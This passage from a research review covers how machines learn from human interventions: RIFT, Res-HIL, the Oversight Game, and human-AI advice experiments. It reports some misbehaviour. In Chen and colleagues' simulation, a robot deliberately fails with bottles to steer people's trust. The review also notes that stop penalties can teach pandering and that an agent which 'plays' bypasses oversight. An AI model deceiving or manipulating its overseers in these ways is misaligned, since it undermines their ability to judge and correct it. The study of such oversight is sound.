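Here *d* and *d*′ range over the face and *r*\* is the true reward, which the robot doesn't know. A small difference means the interventions are informative. Suppose landing is worth 1 and hovering 0. If the supervisor stops only crashes, the difference is 1. If the supervisor also stops hovering, only the landing corner remains and the difference is 0. When the difference is at most ε, any policy that training finds on the face has a true reward within ε of the best on that face.

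The best policy on the face may still be a bad one. Suppose a nervous supervisor stops landings as well as crashes. Hovering is then the only behaviour that avoids interventions, so the difference is 0 and the interventions count as perfectly informative, even though hovering is useless. The measure is reliable only if the supervisor doesn't interrupt good behaviour.

Pronovost and colleagues also prove that if a face contains at least two policies, any fixed way of choosing among them will pick one that isn't the best for some true reward. The robot therefore needs another source of information to choose well on every task.

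### Using earlier training as a guide

Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), gets that information from what the robot learned before supervision began. The robot starts with a policy π₀, typically copied from demonstrations, which is useful but far from perfect. Its score at each step is then

−φ(*s*, *a*) − ωKL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term, weighted by ω, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old policy's. When ω is very small, the robot prioritizes avoiding interventions over staying close to its earlier policy.

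Suppose the earlier policy crashes 50% of the time, lands 40% and hovers 10%. If the supervisor stops only crashes, RIFT removes them and keeps the other two in proportion, giving 80% landing and 20% hovering. RLIF treats landing and hovering equally, so it gives half of each. RIFT also can't, in theory, end up with a higher intervention rate than the policy it started from, while RLIF can if it weights variety too heavily.

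Pronovost and colleagues compared the methods in simulations of the lander, a running robot and a walking one. A policy trained on the true reward acted as supervisor and, in most tests, pressed an emergency stop when the robot's action was worse than the best available by more than a set margin. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF, especially when the margin was wide and the earlier policy was good. The running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving slowly forward.

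Late interventions were particularly damaging to RLIF. With immediate stops, RLIF landed successfully in 62% of test runs and RIFT in 99%. When each stop came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. A late stop penalises whatever the robot is doing at the time, which may be unrelated to the original mistake.

RIFT depends on an earlier policy that contains information the interventions lack. The researchers also tested it with an earlier policy trained only to avoid interventions. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

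It also matters how the learning algorithm treats a stopped run. If it assumes that no further reward is possible after a stop, the robot loses everything it could have earned later. Pronovost and colleagues trained a lander this way with no penalty for interventions, and it still learned to avoid them, while its success rate fell sharply. RIFT instead estimates the value of a stopped run as though it had continued, so the −1 penalty is the only loss. This resembles safe interruptibility, except that RIFT deliberately penalizes the stop.

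### Penalising the steps before a takeover

People usually take over from a physical robot after something has started to go wrong. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) therefore penalise the steps leading up to the takeover. They trained a robot arm to insert pegs, route a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in, and fit a lid into an opening. The arm started with a fixed policy copied from 20 demonstrations, then learned corrections to add to it.

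Each takeover provides two kinds of feedback. The robot learns to copy the difference between the person's action and the one its fixed policy would have chosen. It also loses reward for the last few steps it took on its own:

new reward = task reward − λρ^*i*

Here *i* is 0 for the last step before the takeover, 1 for the step before that, and so on, up to a fixed number of steps. If λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for the last step, 0.05 for the one before it and 0.025 for the one before that. The penalty is smaller for earlier steps because they are less likely to have caused the problem.

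Only the first few takeovers in each attempt carry a penalty. Iavorskaia and colleagues chose this cap so that the penalties wouldn't outweigh the reward for success. With these illustrative numbers, an attempt that succeeded after ten takeovers would lose 1.75 without the cap, more than a success reward of 1. A cap of three takeovers limits the loss to 0.525, but the robot then loses nothing for a fourth takeover.

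The researchers tested each policy from 50 preset starting positions and repeated each training run three times. After ten minutes of training, Res-HIL did better on all five tasks than a method that uses takeovers to train the whole policy and one that learns corrections without human help. It also beat policies trained to copy 100 demonstrations. When the researchers removed parts of the method, copying the person's corrections proved critical to performance, and the penalty substantially improved training efficiency. The robot seems to have learned more from what the person did after taking over than from the takeover itself.

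WHIRL, another robot-learning design from 2026, keeps predicted takeovers out of the task reward. In a combined reward, the designer has to balance the takeover penalty against task success, and every takeover makes the preceding actions look worse at the task. Keeping the two separate lets a sound grasp retain its full task reward even when an anxious operator takes over. But the predictions cover mistaken takeovers as well as justified ones.

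### What mistaken interventions teach

None of these rules separates rightful from wrongful interventions. Iavorskaia and colleagues had operators step in when the arm's motion was likely to cause failure, damage or a deviation it couldn't recover from. But an operator who takes over never sees whether the arm would have recovered. The reward for finishing the task doesn't show this either, because the operator has already changed the attempt.

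Pronovost and colleagues tested what happens when a simulated supervisor makes random mistakes. These are the success rates in Lunar Lander, measured after training with no supervisor present:

| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 66% | 99% |
| Wrongly stops 40% of normal-length runs | 58% | 97% |
| Wrongly stops 90% of normal-length runs | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of normal-length runs | 59% | 61% |
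| Misses 90% of the steps it should stop | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's results varied a lot between training runs, so its small rises and falls mean little. RIFT's tolerance of wrongful stops is less remarkable than it looks in the table, because wrongful stops are rare at any single step. If a landing takes 200 steps, a 90% chance of a wrongful stop somewhere in the run is only about 1.1% per step. A good step then loses 0.011 on average and a bad one loses 1, so the two are easy to distinguish. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the decline at the highest rates to missing data, because a wrongful stop ends the run and the robot gets no data from the steps that would have followed.

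Real supervisors are unlikely to make mistakes so evenly. If they are quicker to stop unfamiliar proposals, the −1 rule encourages pandering, just as a reward for each acceptance does. More training averages out random mistakes, but with a consistent bias like this, it only makes the machine better at predicting which proposals its supervisors dislike.

One experiment with the lander comes close to this case. The researchers widened the range of speeds and heights that triggered a stop until it overlapped with the expert's own successful landings. RIFT still landed, but it approached much more slowly than either the expert or its earlier policy, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt. The robot had learned the supervisor's excessive caution. That did little harm here, because a slow landing still counts as a success, but it would be a problem for a robot that delivers urgent medicine.

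### Paying to ask

In the robot experiments, the person decides when to intervene, but in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the machine decides whether an intervention is possible. A pretrained agent proposes an action, and an added control layer chooses to *play* (go ahead) or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* the agent or to *oversee* it.

| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
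|---|---|---|
| **The agent plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **The agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

When the agent plays instead of asking, it bypasses the person, even if she wanted to oversee it. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention to isolate what would make an agent defer voluntarily. Their agent learns to ask because asking improves its reward. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the person wants.

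In the main version, both players receive the same reward at each step:

*R* = −λ*V* − *c*ₐ*A* − *c*ₒ*O*

*V* is 1 if the agent carries out an unsafe action, *A* is 1 if it asks, and *O* is 1 if the person oversees; each is otherwise 0. With λ = 50 and penalties of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, a consultation reduces the reward by 0.2. If overseeing always prevents the harm and the choice has no later effects, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

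If the person wrongly rejects a safe action, the pair loses the same 0.2 as if she had overseen and approved it. This penalty covers the attention spent on the question but not the lost benefit of the action. A separate theorem shows that if every correction is at most ε worse than the agent's usual behaviour, the total loss on the original task is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, which would be the entire reward for reaching the goal in the gridworld.

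### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 applies when a single function, Φ, tracks both players' incentives. If either player changes policy alone, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The values of the agent and the human can then be written as

*V*ᴬ = Φ + *U*ᴬ and *V*ᴴ = Φ + *U*ᴴ

where *U*ᴬ depends only on the person's policy and *U*ᴴ only on the agent's. The theorem also needs the *ask-burden assumption*, which is that switching from asking to playing never lowers the person's separate term: *U*ᴴ(play) ≥ *U*ᴴ(ask). Under these conditions,

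if *V*ᴬ(play) ≥ *V*ᴬ(ask), then *V*ᴴ(play) ≥ *V*ᴴ(ask)

In the proof, *U*ᴬ stays the same when the agent switches from asking to playing, so any gain to the agent is a rise in Φ. The person's payoff changes by that rise plus the change in *U*ᴴ, and neither is negative. So an agent that gains by acting alone can't make her worse off.

The ask-burden assumption excludes people who benefit from the questions themselves. A trainee doctor might learn from each case that a diagnostic program refers to her. If playing raises Φ by 3 but deprives her of learning worth 5, the program gains 3 and she loses 2 overall.

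Overman and Bayati acknowledge that Theorem 1 is straightforward when the rewards are identical, since anything that raises the agent's value also raises the person's. The difficult part is writing a shared reward that captures what the person cares about. They also show that if each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by playing. In a version of their gridworld with unequal charges, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the limit is 200, or four times the penalty for stepping into lava. That limit is too loose to be reassuring.

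Theorem 2 concerns the shared reward. Let *C*(π) be the expected total charge for asking and overseeing when the two players follow the pair of policies π. Among all pairs that never carry out an unsafe action, choose the one with the lowest charge, π\*. Then

*C*(π′) ≥ *C*(π\*)

for every safe pair π′ that changes only one player's policy. Neither player can save attention alone without making the pair unsafe. The theorem assumes that a safe pair exists, and it doesn't cover a player who saves attention by accepting some danger.

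A large enough penalty is supposed to rule that out. The required size is

λ > (*c*ₐ + *c*ₒ)/((1 − γ)η)

where η is a minimum chance of a violation that every unsafe pair must reach. With charges of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 is enough only if every unsafe pair has more than a 40% chance of a violation. If η is 1%, the penalty must exceed 2,000.

A designer can't rely on the formula alone to set λ, because this result has two weaknesses. Policies that choose partly at random can have an arbitrarily small chance of a violation, so there may be no minimum η that covers them all. The proof also counts every violation at its full penalty, even though discounting makes later penalties smaller.

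### Learning when to ask in a gridworld

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then blocked its route with lava in three places without changing its policy. The control layer and a simulated person learned separately from the shared reward, which included the penalty of 50, deductions of 0.1 and a further deduction of 0.05 per step. The simulated person could recognise lava but knew nothing about the goal. When she oversaw a question, the system picked a safe move at random.

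Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training rounds. Both players intervened on about half of the steps at first, and this rate settled at 28.2%. They learned to ask and oversee near the lava and otherwise let the agent continue. The agent reached the goal even when the corrections were random, because its original policy resumed after each one.

In another version, asking reduced only the agent's reward, by 0.05, and overseeing reduced only the person's, by 0.5. Violations again reached zero, but the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the person oversaw about 32%. On at least about 8% of steps, therefore, the agent asked and the person did not oversee. Raising the person's penalty for overseeing didn't make the agent ask correspondingly less often, because the agent was penalized only for asking.

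### Tool-use tasks with a language model as the person

The larger test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants operate simulated tools and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one, a user is hosting a party from 8 PM and asks the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email. It isn't clear which emails count as invitations, and the user doesn't say when access should end.

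Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, turned each scenario into a fixed diagram of steps, risks and rewards. In the smart lock scenario, acting alone has an 80% chance of a violation at the guest list step and a 75% chance at the access time step. Each violation reduces the reward by 40, and asking or overseeing reduces it by 3. Finishing the task earns 30, a safe partial result 27, and halting at the guest list step 6. Oversight at the guest list step leads to a halt 30% of the time.

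An assistant that never asks earns 30 − 0.80 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32 on average. One that asks at every step, with the person overseeing each time, gets about −18. Overman and Bayati put the value of asking only at the two risky steps at about 21, but this appears to subtract 6 for both consultations together and ignore the chance of a halt. Subtracting 6 for each consultation, as they do for constant asking, gives 0.3 × (6 − 6) + 0.7 × (27 − 12) = 10.5 if the task ends with the partial result, or 12.6 if it succeeds fully. Selective asking is still clearly the best of the three, as the researchers intended when they chose the deduction of 3.

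Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the person, and each learned separately from the shared reward. They trained on 114 scenarios, and the researchers tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. These are the rates at which each copy asked or oversaw:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
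| **Risky steps: agent asks** | about 85% | 99.4% |
| **Risky steps: "person" oversees** | about 85% | 99.8% |
| **Safe steps: agent asks** | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| **Safe steps: "person" oversees** | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The models already recognised most risky steps before training, so the biggest change was that they stopped consulting each other about harmless ones. They had instructions to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or risky, and the description of a risky step could make the ambiguity obvious. For example, the description of the second decision in the smart lock scenario included the fact that the user had given no end time.

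The language model in the person's role decided only whether to oversee. It never examined the guest list or rejected a particular plan, because the diagram fixed what happened after oversight and guaranteed that this caused no violation. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a reviewer would catch a bad plan, reject a good one, or grow careless after many approvals. It also doesn't show that the agent could learn alongside someone with different knowledge and habits, since both players started as the same model and received nearly the same information. Nor would a real person adjust her behaviour to the shared reward through thousands of training examples. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

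### When each side has private information

In the Oversight Game, both players have the same information about the situation. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a version where the machine knows how good its proposal is and the person knows what she values. The decision in each round doesn't affect the next situation, but the players remember what they have learned. The work is entirely theoretical.

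In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp of an item on a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the floor operator can't see this. The grasp is worth 430 to her on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she values the grasp at

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. A question reduces the reward by 100, while overseeing doesn't reduce it. If the robot finds a damaged bracket, it knows the load will probably fall. But asking would reduce the reward by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead, even though both players want to keep the load from falling.

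The failure disappears if she understands that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. She then knows from the question that the bracket is damaged, and she stops the grasp. This outcome is worth −100 instead of −840.

The robot must also consider that it doesn't know her values. Some operators would still want the grasp with a damaged bracket. If *b* is the probability that she is the kind who would stop it, asking is worthwhile when

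*b* > 100/840 ≈ 0.12

This condition doesn't depend on her initial estimate of the danger, because the question itself reveals the damage. If she ignores what the question implies, the robot should ask only if she also thinks the chance of damage is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. When the first condition holds but the second doesn't, the robot knows of a harm that she would want to prevent, and nobody prevents it. In the example, *b* is 0.5 and her estimate is 30%, just below the threshold.

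Asking about every grasp wouldn't solve the problem, because the questions would no longer distinguish damaged brackets from sound ones. An operator who put the chance of damage at 30% would approve every grasp. One who put it at 40% would calculate an expected value of −78 per grasp and stop them all, including sound ones worth 430. By her own estimate, 60% of these rejections would be wrongful, even though she hadn't reasoned badly. As in the file deletion game of Garber and colleagues, the most direct remedy is to let the machine share its information with the operator.

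Tong describes two ways an operator who initially ignores the meaning of a question could still learn. One is through accidents. If the bracket is damaged, a grasp has a 90% chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, and neither ever happens if the bracket is sound. A single accident therefore convinces her that the bracket is damaged, but she usually learns this only after an accident.

The robot could instead ask before a dangerous grasp even though she will approve it this time. If she later recognises that it asks only about damaged brackets, she will stop the next dangerous grasp. The robot loses reward for the question immediately and benefits a round later, so *b* has to be higher, above 0.12/γ (about 0.13 if γ is 0.9). Tong compares this plan only with never asking, and doesn't establish whether it is better than learning from accidents.

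## Experiments with people who accept or reject a machine's decisions

The operator in Tong's warehouse is hypothetical, and many of the training experiments used programs as supervisors. Real people distrust machines that work well, skip checks that take effort and stick to their first answer. Researchers can measure these habits in a controlled experiment because they know which of the machine's decisions were correct.

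### A robot that clears a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked people to clear a table with a robot arm. The table held three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could let it continue or step in and pick up the object. The team's reward depended on the object and on what happened:

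| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The robot succeeds** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **The robot fails** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| **The person steps in** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scoring has no separate penalty for wrongful rejection. If the person takes the glass from a robot that would have moved it safely, the team gets 0 instead of 3. To maximize expected reward, the person should let the robot try the glass if its chance of success is above 75%, the can if the chance is above 67%, and the bottles whatever the chance.

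People don't know the robot's chance of success, so Chen and colleagues modelled their trust in it as a number from 1 to 7. The number rises or falls after each success, failure or intervention. If *b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with an object, which depends on trust, the expected reward for letting it continue is

*b* × (reward for success) + (1 − *b*) × (reward for failure)

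The probability that the person lets the robot continue then comes from the off-switch game's formula for a fallible person, with β = 1 and this expected reward in place of *U*.

Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass expects a reward of −3 from the attempt and allows it 5% of the time. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects a reward of 1.8 and allows it 86% of the time. With a bottle, even someone who puts the chance at 50% lets the robot continue 62% of the time.

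The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 online participants. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further if it had been high. The model predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). Because the model also had more adjustable parameters, the fit alone is weak evidence for it.

The main test involved 201 people who watched videos of the robot online and 20 who worked beside a real one. Half of each group had a robot that planned with the trust model. It moved the bottles first and the glass last. The other half had a robot that ignored changes in trust and went for the glass first, which carried the highest reward. Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was a wrongful rejection.

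Online, people working with the trust-based robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The team's total reward was significantly higher in both experiments.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. A success with the glass raised trust more when it came early, which helped the other robot reach a similar average. The trust-based robot benefited because people already trusted it when it reached for the glass. Moving bottles first is harmless if a robot never drops anything, but a clumsy robot could gain undeserved trust by using the same order.

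### When a trusted robot earns less

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, while stopping it gives 0, so this robot earns a higher reward if people distrust it when it goes for the glass.

The researchers also cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 and let the simulated robot fail on purpose. The best plan was to reach for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, trust was already low and the robot could go for the glass. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to stop it at the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

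This test had no human participants, so real people might react differently to the dropped bottles. The plan also relies on deceiving people about how well the robot handles bottles. Chen and colleagues considered it because their arm couldn't speak. If it could, a believable warning about the glass would score higher, because the team would also keep as many as 0.9 points for the bottles.

### Why the most accurate adviser may not be the best

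Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who receives a recommendation and either accepts it or solves the task alone. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the task also costs λ in time and effort:

| | The final answer is right | The final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts** | 1 | −β |
| **The person solves the task** | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

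The expected value of these payoffs is the *expected team utility*. If the person is right with probability *a* when working alone, accepting is the better choice when the AI's confidence is at least

*a* − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never errs (*a* = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Solving the task themselves is always worth 0.5, and accepting a recommendation with 80% confidence is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The AI's accuracy matters only when its confidence is above the threshold, because the person otherwise ignores it.

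Suppose two classifiers each judge 100 cases, and their stated confidence matches their accuracy. The first is 95% confident on 40 cases and 70% confident on 60, so it gets 80 right. The second is 95% confident on 60 cases and guesses on the other 40, so it gets 77 right. The team's expected utility is 40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5 = 66 with the first classifier and 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5 = 74 with the second.

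The less accurate classifier scores higher because it saves the person work. The person solves 20 fewer cases, which saves 10 points, while the team gets 97 answers right instead of 98, which loses 2. By choosing λ, the designer therefore decides how many extra mistakes to accept for each hour of the reviewer's time saved.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximize expected team utility and compared them with classifiers trained in the usual way. With the values above, the new training raised team utility by between 0 and 0.10 per case for simple linear classifiers across six datasets. The largest gain was on artificial data, where utility rose from 0.52 to 0.63 while the classifier's own accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points. On hospital records used to predict deaths, utility rose from 0.69 to 0.76 and accuracy barely changed. On one set of credit data, the new classifier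 had low confidence in all its predictions, so the person had to do all the work.

These gains are calculated from the classifier's stated probabilities. When the researchers instead scored answers by whether they were actually right, the new training lowered the total reward in 9 of 12 comparisons. They also tested no people, only a simulated person who trusts the AI's confidence completely and always makes the choice with the higher expected value. The argument that accuracy isn't enough still holds, but this 2020 work doesn't establish that the training method helps a real reviewer. Later experiments tested its assumptions about people.

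### Paying reviewers to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues used the same payoffs in their experiment with distorted images and added a bonus, θ, for people who solved a task correctly themselves. If a right answer earns γ and a wrong one loses nothing, a person who is right with probability *a* should accept only when the AI's chance of being right is at least

*a* + (θ*a* − λ)/γ

The bonus offsets the effort when θ = λ/*a*. If someone who is right 80% of the time values the effort at 1 penny, this bonus is 1.25 pence. The experiment's flat bonus (3 pence on top of a 3-pence reward) raises the threshold to 0.8 + (2.4 − 1)/3 = 1.27, so this person would do better to refuse even an AI that is always right.

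Each of the three groups had 60 people and five minutes to classify up to 30 images:

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer where the AI does better** | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| **Accepted it where people do better** | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| **Right answers where the AI does better** | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| **Right answers where people do better** | 50% | 48% | 57% |
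| **Right answers overall** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Images completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

People in both bonus groups got more of the images in the first row right, even though that row appears to show a surge in wrongful rejections. Many chose to solve the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. The rate of this copying was 45% with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted one and 17% with none. A count of refusals would therefore greatly overstate how often people rejected correct advice, and Holstein and colleagues don't give a separate rate for those rejections.

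The targeted bonus helped most on images where people do better than the AI, which was its purpose. Its overall benefit is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point rise in accuracy as statistically significant, but the rise is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a conventional comparison would need roughly 2,000 people per group to detect an effect that small reliably. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes, against 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the flat one, so a designer who ranked the three schemes by throughput would put the targeted bonus last.

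### Correct advice that people turn down

Effort and pay explain why people accept too much. *Beyond AI advice* finds that they also reject too much. It re-analyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It splits the accuracy of people who receive advice into three parts:

accuracy = *p*ₕ*p*ₐ + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₐ)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₐ*H*

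Here *p*ₕ and *p*ₐ are the accuracy of the person and the AI when each works alone. The hit rate, *H*, is how often a person who at first disagrees with the AI's advice adopts it when it is correct, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is how often they adopt it when it is wrong. The first term covers cases where both are right from the start, the second covers wrong advice that the person resists, and the third covers the person's mistakes that the advice corrects.

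Across the datasets, *H* was 34% and *F* was 20%. If people are right 70% of the time alone and the AI is right 77% of the time, the formula gives 75% for people with advice, which is better than people alone but worse than the AI. In signal detection terms, the reviewers' sensitivity is about 0.4, compared with 2.1 for the hypothetical reviewer who rejects 10% of correct decisions and 80% of wrong ones. Part of this gap arises because *H* and *F* cover only disagreements.

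The alternative is the tie-breaking scheme, in which people answer without seeing the AI's advice. The two methods make different mistakes:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person sees the advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right (21% of all cases): wrongful rejection** | 66% | 29% |
| **The AI is wrong (13% of all cases): wrongful acceptance** | 20% | 53% |

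The second person often makes the same mistake as the AI, perhaps because some cases mislead almost everyone. Tie-breaking still increased accuracy in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because the AI was right in most disagreements.

That result counts every wrong answer equally. Based on the rates in the table, tie-breaking prevents about 7.8 wrongful rejections per 100 cases and adds about 4.3 wrongful acceptances. Showing people the advice is better if a wrongful acceptance does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. Tie-breaking also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The comparison combines people's answers from earlier studies, so it can't show how a second reviewer would behave after learning that a colleague and an AI disagreed.

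Explanations didn't solve the problem. Four of the datasets included versions in which the AI explained its answers, and tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons with those versions. It was less accurate in three, all on a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the second person did little better than chance. The AI was right 87% of the time, and people would have done better by accepting more of its advice.

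Advice can also mislead people who are willing to use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient is ill, and a test raises the chance to 75%. The AI has read the same test and also reports 75%. A doctor who counts the test twice raises the odds from 3:1 to 9:1 and becomes 90% sure. If treatment is justified only above 80%, the doctor treats a patient who should have waited.

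In this model, when people and a weak AI share a moderate amount of evidence, the AI can leave them worse off than no AI, though a more capable AI can make up for people counting the shared evidence twice. If nearly all the evidence is shared, the AI's help is never the best option. This double counting would mostly not show up in the re-analysis of the ten datasets, because being too sure of an answer doesn't change a yes-or-no choice.

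### Checking claims against people in debt

When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment for the creditor after checking the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the claim is too old. It recommends an answer for each and cites supporting passages from the case files.

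Sixty-six law students were trained to review claims, and half of them were given the assistant. Each student had 12 claims and up to ten minutes per claim. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 12.8 seconds less, a reduction of about a quarter.

In this experiment, people accepted or rejected the creditor's claim and the AI only advised them, so the error rates below count wrong decisions about claims. Three trained reviewers had determined the right answers by majority vote. Each group of students completed 204 reviews.

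| Kind of defect | Sound claims wrongly rejected, without and with the assistant | Defective claims wrongly accepted, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Bars the judgment (11 reviews)** | 18%, 9% | 27%, 18% |
| **Reduces the amount owed (18 reviews)** | 7%, 9% | 39%, 6% |
| **Requires an amendment (44 reviews)** | 31%, 18% | 14%, 11% |

Most of the rates improved in both columns, which people can't achieve by simply accepting or rejecting more claims. But there were few defective claims, so the fall from 27% to 18% in the first row means two wrongful acceptances instead of three. The wrongful rejections in that row fell from about 35 to about 17, which is better evidence that the assistant helped.

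A reviewer can be right about most claims and still be wrong about most of the ones they reject. On the requirement that covers the age of the claim, 59% of rejections were wrong without the assistant and 43% with it, because sound claims greatly outnumbered defective ones.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they followed some wrong recommendations on claims that unaided students judged correctly. How much they added to the assistant's accuracy is unclear. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but never by more than 3 percentage points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the advantage statistically significant.

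### Capping the harm from bad advice

A designer may find it hard to say how many points a wrongful acceptance should lose. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) use limits instead of payoffs in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*. One limit applies to *counterfactual harm*, defined here as the AI leaving out the correct answer when the person already has it. Another applies to cases where the person's last proposal misses the answer and the AI doesn't supply it either.

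In one experiment, 50 people estimated the number of shapes in cluttered pictures across 1,000 interactions. A participant saw a picture for one second and gave a range of three numbers. The AI replied with its own set of plausible numbers. The participant then saw the picture for another half second and could revise the range. After the AI replied once more, the participant gave a final answer.

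The AI's set includes every number whose score falls below a threshold, and the algorithm adjusts the threshold after each picture:

new threshold = old threshold + η(*E* − ε)

Here *E* is 1 if the AI caused counterfactual harm and 0 otherwise, ε is the permitted rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 5%, one harmful omission raises the threshold by 0.95η, which makes later sets larger. Each picture without one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 such pictures cancel one omission, but the threshold can't fall below 0. Noorani and colleagues prove that the average rate of such harm stays below ε + (1 + η)/(η*T*) after *T* pictures, however people behave. If η is 0.1 and *T* is 1,000, the rate can exceed the limit by at most 1.1 percentage points.

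The limit controls what the AI shows people, but people still decide how to use it. In the group with a 5% limit, people whose first answer was right abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the AI left it out and 5.1% of the time when the AI included it. Some of that difference may arise because harder pictures confuse both people and the AI. But participants randomly assigned to a 30% limit also gave up right answers more often, which suggests that the omissions themselves mislead people.

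This approach still requires someone to choose numbers for the limits. It also requires knowing the correct answer after every case. That's easy when the task is to count triangles, but a hospital rarely learns what a rejected dose would have done.

### Trained overseers and real stakes

Laboratory payoffs are small or imaginary. Chen and colleagues paid their participants a fixed $1 online or $10 in person, so a broken glass would have lost them points but no money. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, a wrong answer meant missing out on a few pence. Nurses and judges risk much more. Fear of blame can make reviewers reject more of a machine's decisions, but it could also make them follow the machine to protect themselves.

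The ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* include specialists such as dermatologists and doctors with at least five years' experience of colonoscopy. Across the five datasets that allowed a comparison, tie-breaking beat advice by 8 percentage points for the least accurate third of participants and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. The more accurate participants were not systematically better at telling good advice from bad. Expertise in a task may therefore not be enough to judge a machine's decisions well, though these specialists judged recorded cases, with no patient waiting for treatment.

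Errors were also common in these experiments. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases across the ten datasets, and in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, more than half of the recommendations were planted errors. People had regular reminders to be careful, and most sessions were short. Even the students' four-hour session can't show whether a reviewer would notice the first bad decision after a month of good ones.

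Worledge and colleagues directly compared their laboratory experiment with work at the Los Angeles court. They examined 92 default judgment requests that the court had handled and found six with defects that should have barred a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92. Unaided students in the experiment caught 73% of such defects, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per claim, while the court's attorneys have about four minutes and no standard checklist. The researchers are planning a year-long study of the assistant at the court.

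## Field studies: judging an override when the rejected decision was never carried out

Choudhury and colleagues could count wrongful rejections because they had planted the errors themselves. Hospitals and courts have no list of which decisions were correct, so anyone who wants to penalise wrongful rejections there has to estimate how many there were.

### A hundred rejections with no results

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals. Reviewers accept 900 of them, and 855 of those prove correct. The other 100 were never carried out, so anywhere from 0 to 100 of them could have been correct and therefore wrongfully rejected. The machine's accuracy could be anything from 85.5% to 95.5%.

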